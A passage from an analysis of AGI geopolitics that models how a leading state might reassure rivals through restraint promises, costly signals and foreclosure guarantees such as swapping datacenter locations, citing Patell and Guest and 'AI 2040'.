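### Reassurance about intentions

If too much doubt remains, the prover can try to change what its rival expects it to do with AGI. Patell and Guest call this "restraint", meaning a decision not to threaten other countries' survival even if its AI would make that easy. They write about the United States, but any country in the lead could try the same.

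The attack rule can also account for restraint. Let *q* be the probability that a prover with AGI would use it to dominate the verifier. If domination is all the verifier fears, it tolerates a suspicion of up to *C*/(*q* × *L*). With *C* at 5 and *L* at 100, lowering *q* from 1 to 0.5 raises the tolerable suspicion from 5 to 10 percent. A prover whose evidence had reduced suspicion only to 8 percent would then be safe from attack.

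However, a promise of good behavior does not reduce the risk of accidents. If 30 of the 100 units of loss come from the fear that the prover would lose control of its system, then with *q* at 0.5 the expected loss from a real project is 30 + (0.5 × 70), or 65. The tolerable suspicion is then 7.7 percent, so the same prover would still be in danger.

A promise also has to be credible. A state can make it more credible by sending a costly signal, an act that an aggressive state would be less willing to take or that gives the state more to lose from later aggression. For example, a president who publicly promised to respect other countries' sovereignty would damage their reputation by breaking that promise. Patell and Guest identify two reasons why costly signals work badly for AGI.

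The power shift problem is that a state with AGI may face trivial consequences for breaking a promise. An aggressive government could behave well until it had an overwhelming advantage, then do as it liked. Other countries usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but they may be unable to once one state dominates them. American voters may not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary either, especially if the United States seems to benefit.

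The type shift problem is that intentions change. A rival may believe today's president and still worry about the next one, or about how great power will change the current one. Such changes can happen quickly. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, under a new president. No inspection of a government's present intentions could rule out such a change.

Patell and Guest find it difficult to make a promise of restraint credible when a rival is certain that the United States alone will obtain AGI. They are more hopeful when the rival doubts that AGI would bring a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get it, or that the United States would use it for conquest. The restraint may also need to last only until the rival catches up. Such promises usefully supplement evidence that a state has no near-AGI capability, because that evidence strengthens the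 rival's doubt that AGI is near. But if the evidence fails and the rival becomes sure that AGI is coming, the promises will also be least convincing.

The prover could instead make aggression physically difficult, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Many of the mechanisms they discuss depend on technology that does not exist. *AI 2040* proposes a related arrangement using ordinary buildings. China would put its new datacenters in Canada and the United States would put its own in Mongolia, so each country's datacenters would be vulnerable to the other's forces if the deal collapsed.

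Unlike a promise, a datacenter in Mongolia would still be there after an election. But a rival could not reach computers hidden at home. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that either government might use its power to destroy the other's computers for reasons unrelated to AGI. China might do so if it thought its own economy would suffer less from the loss.
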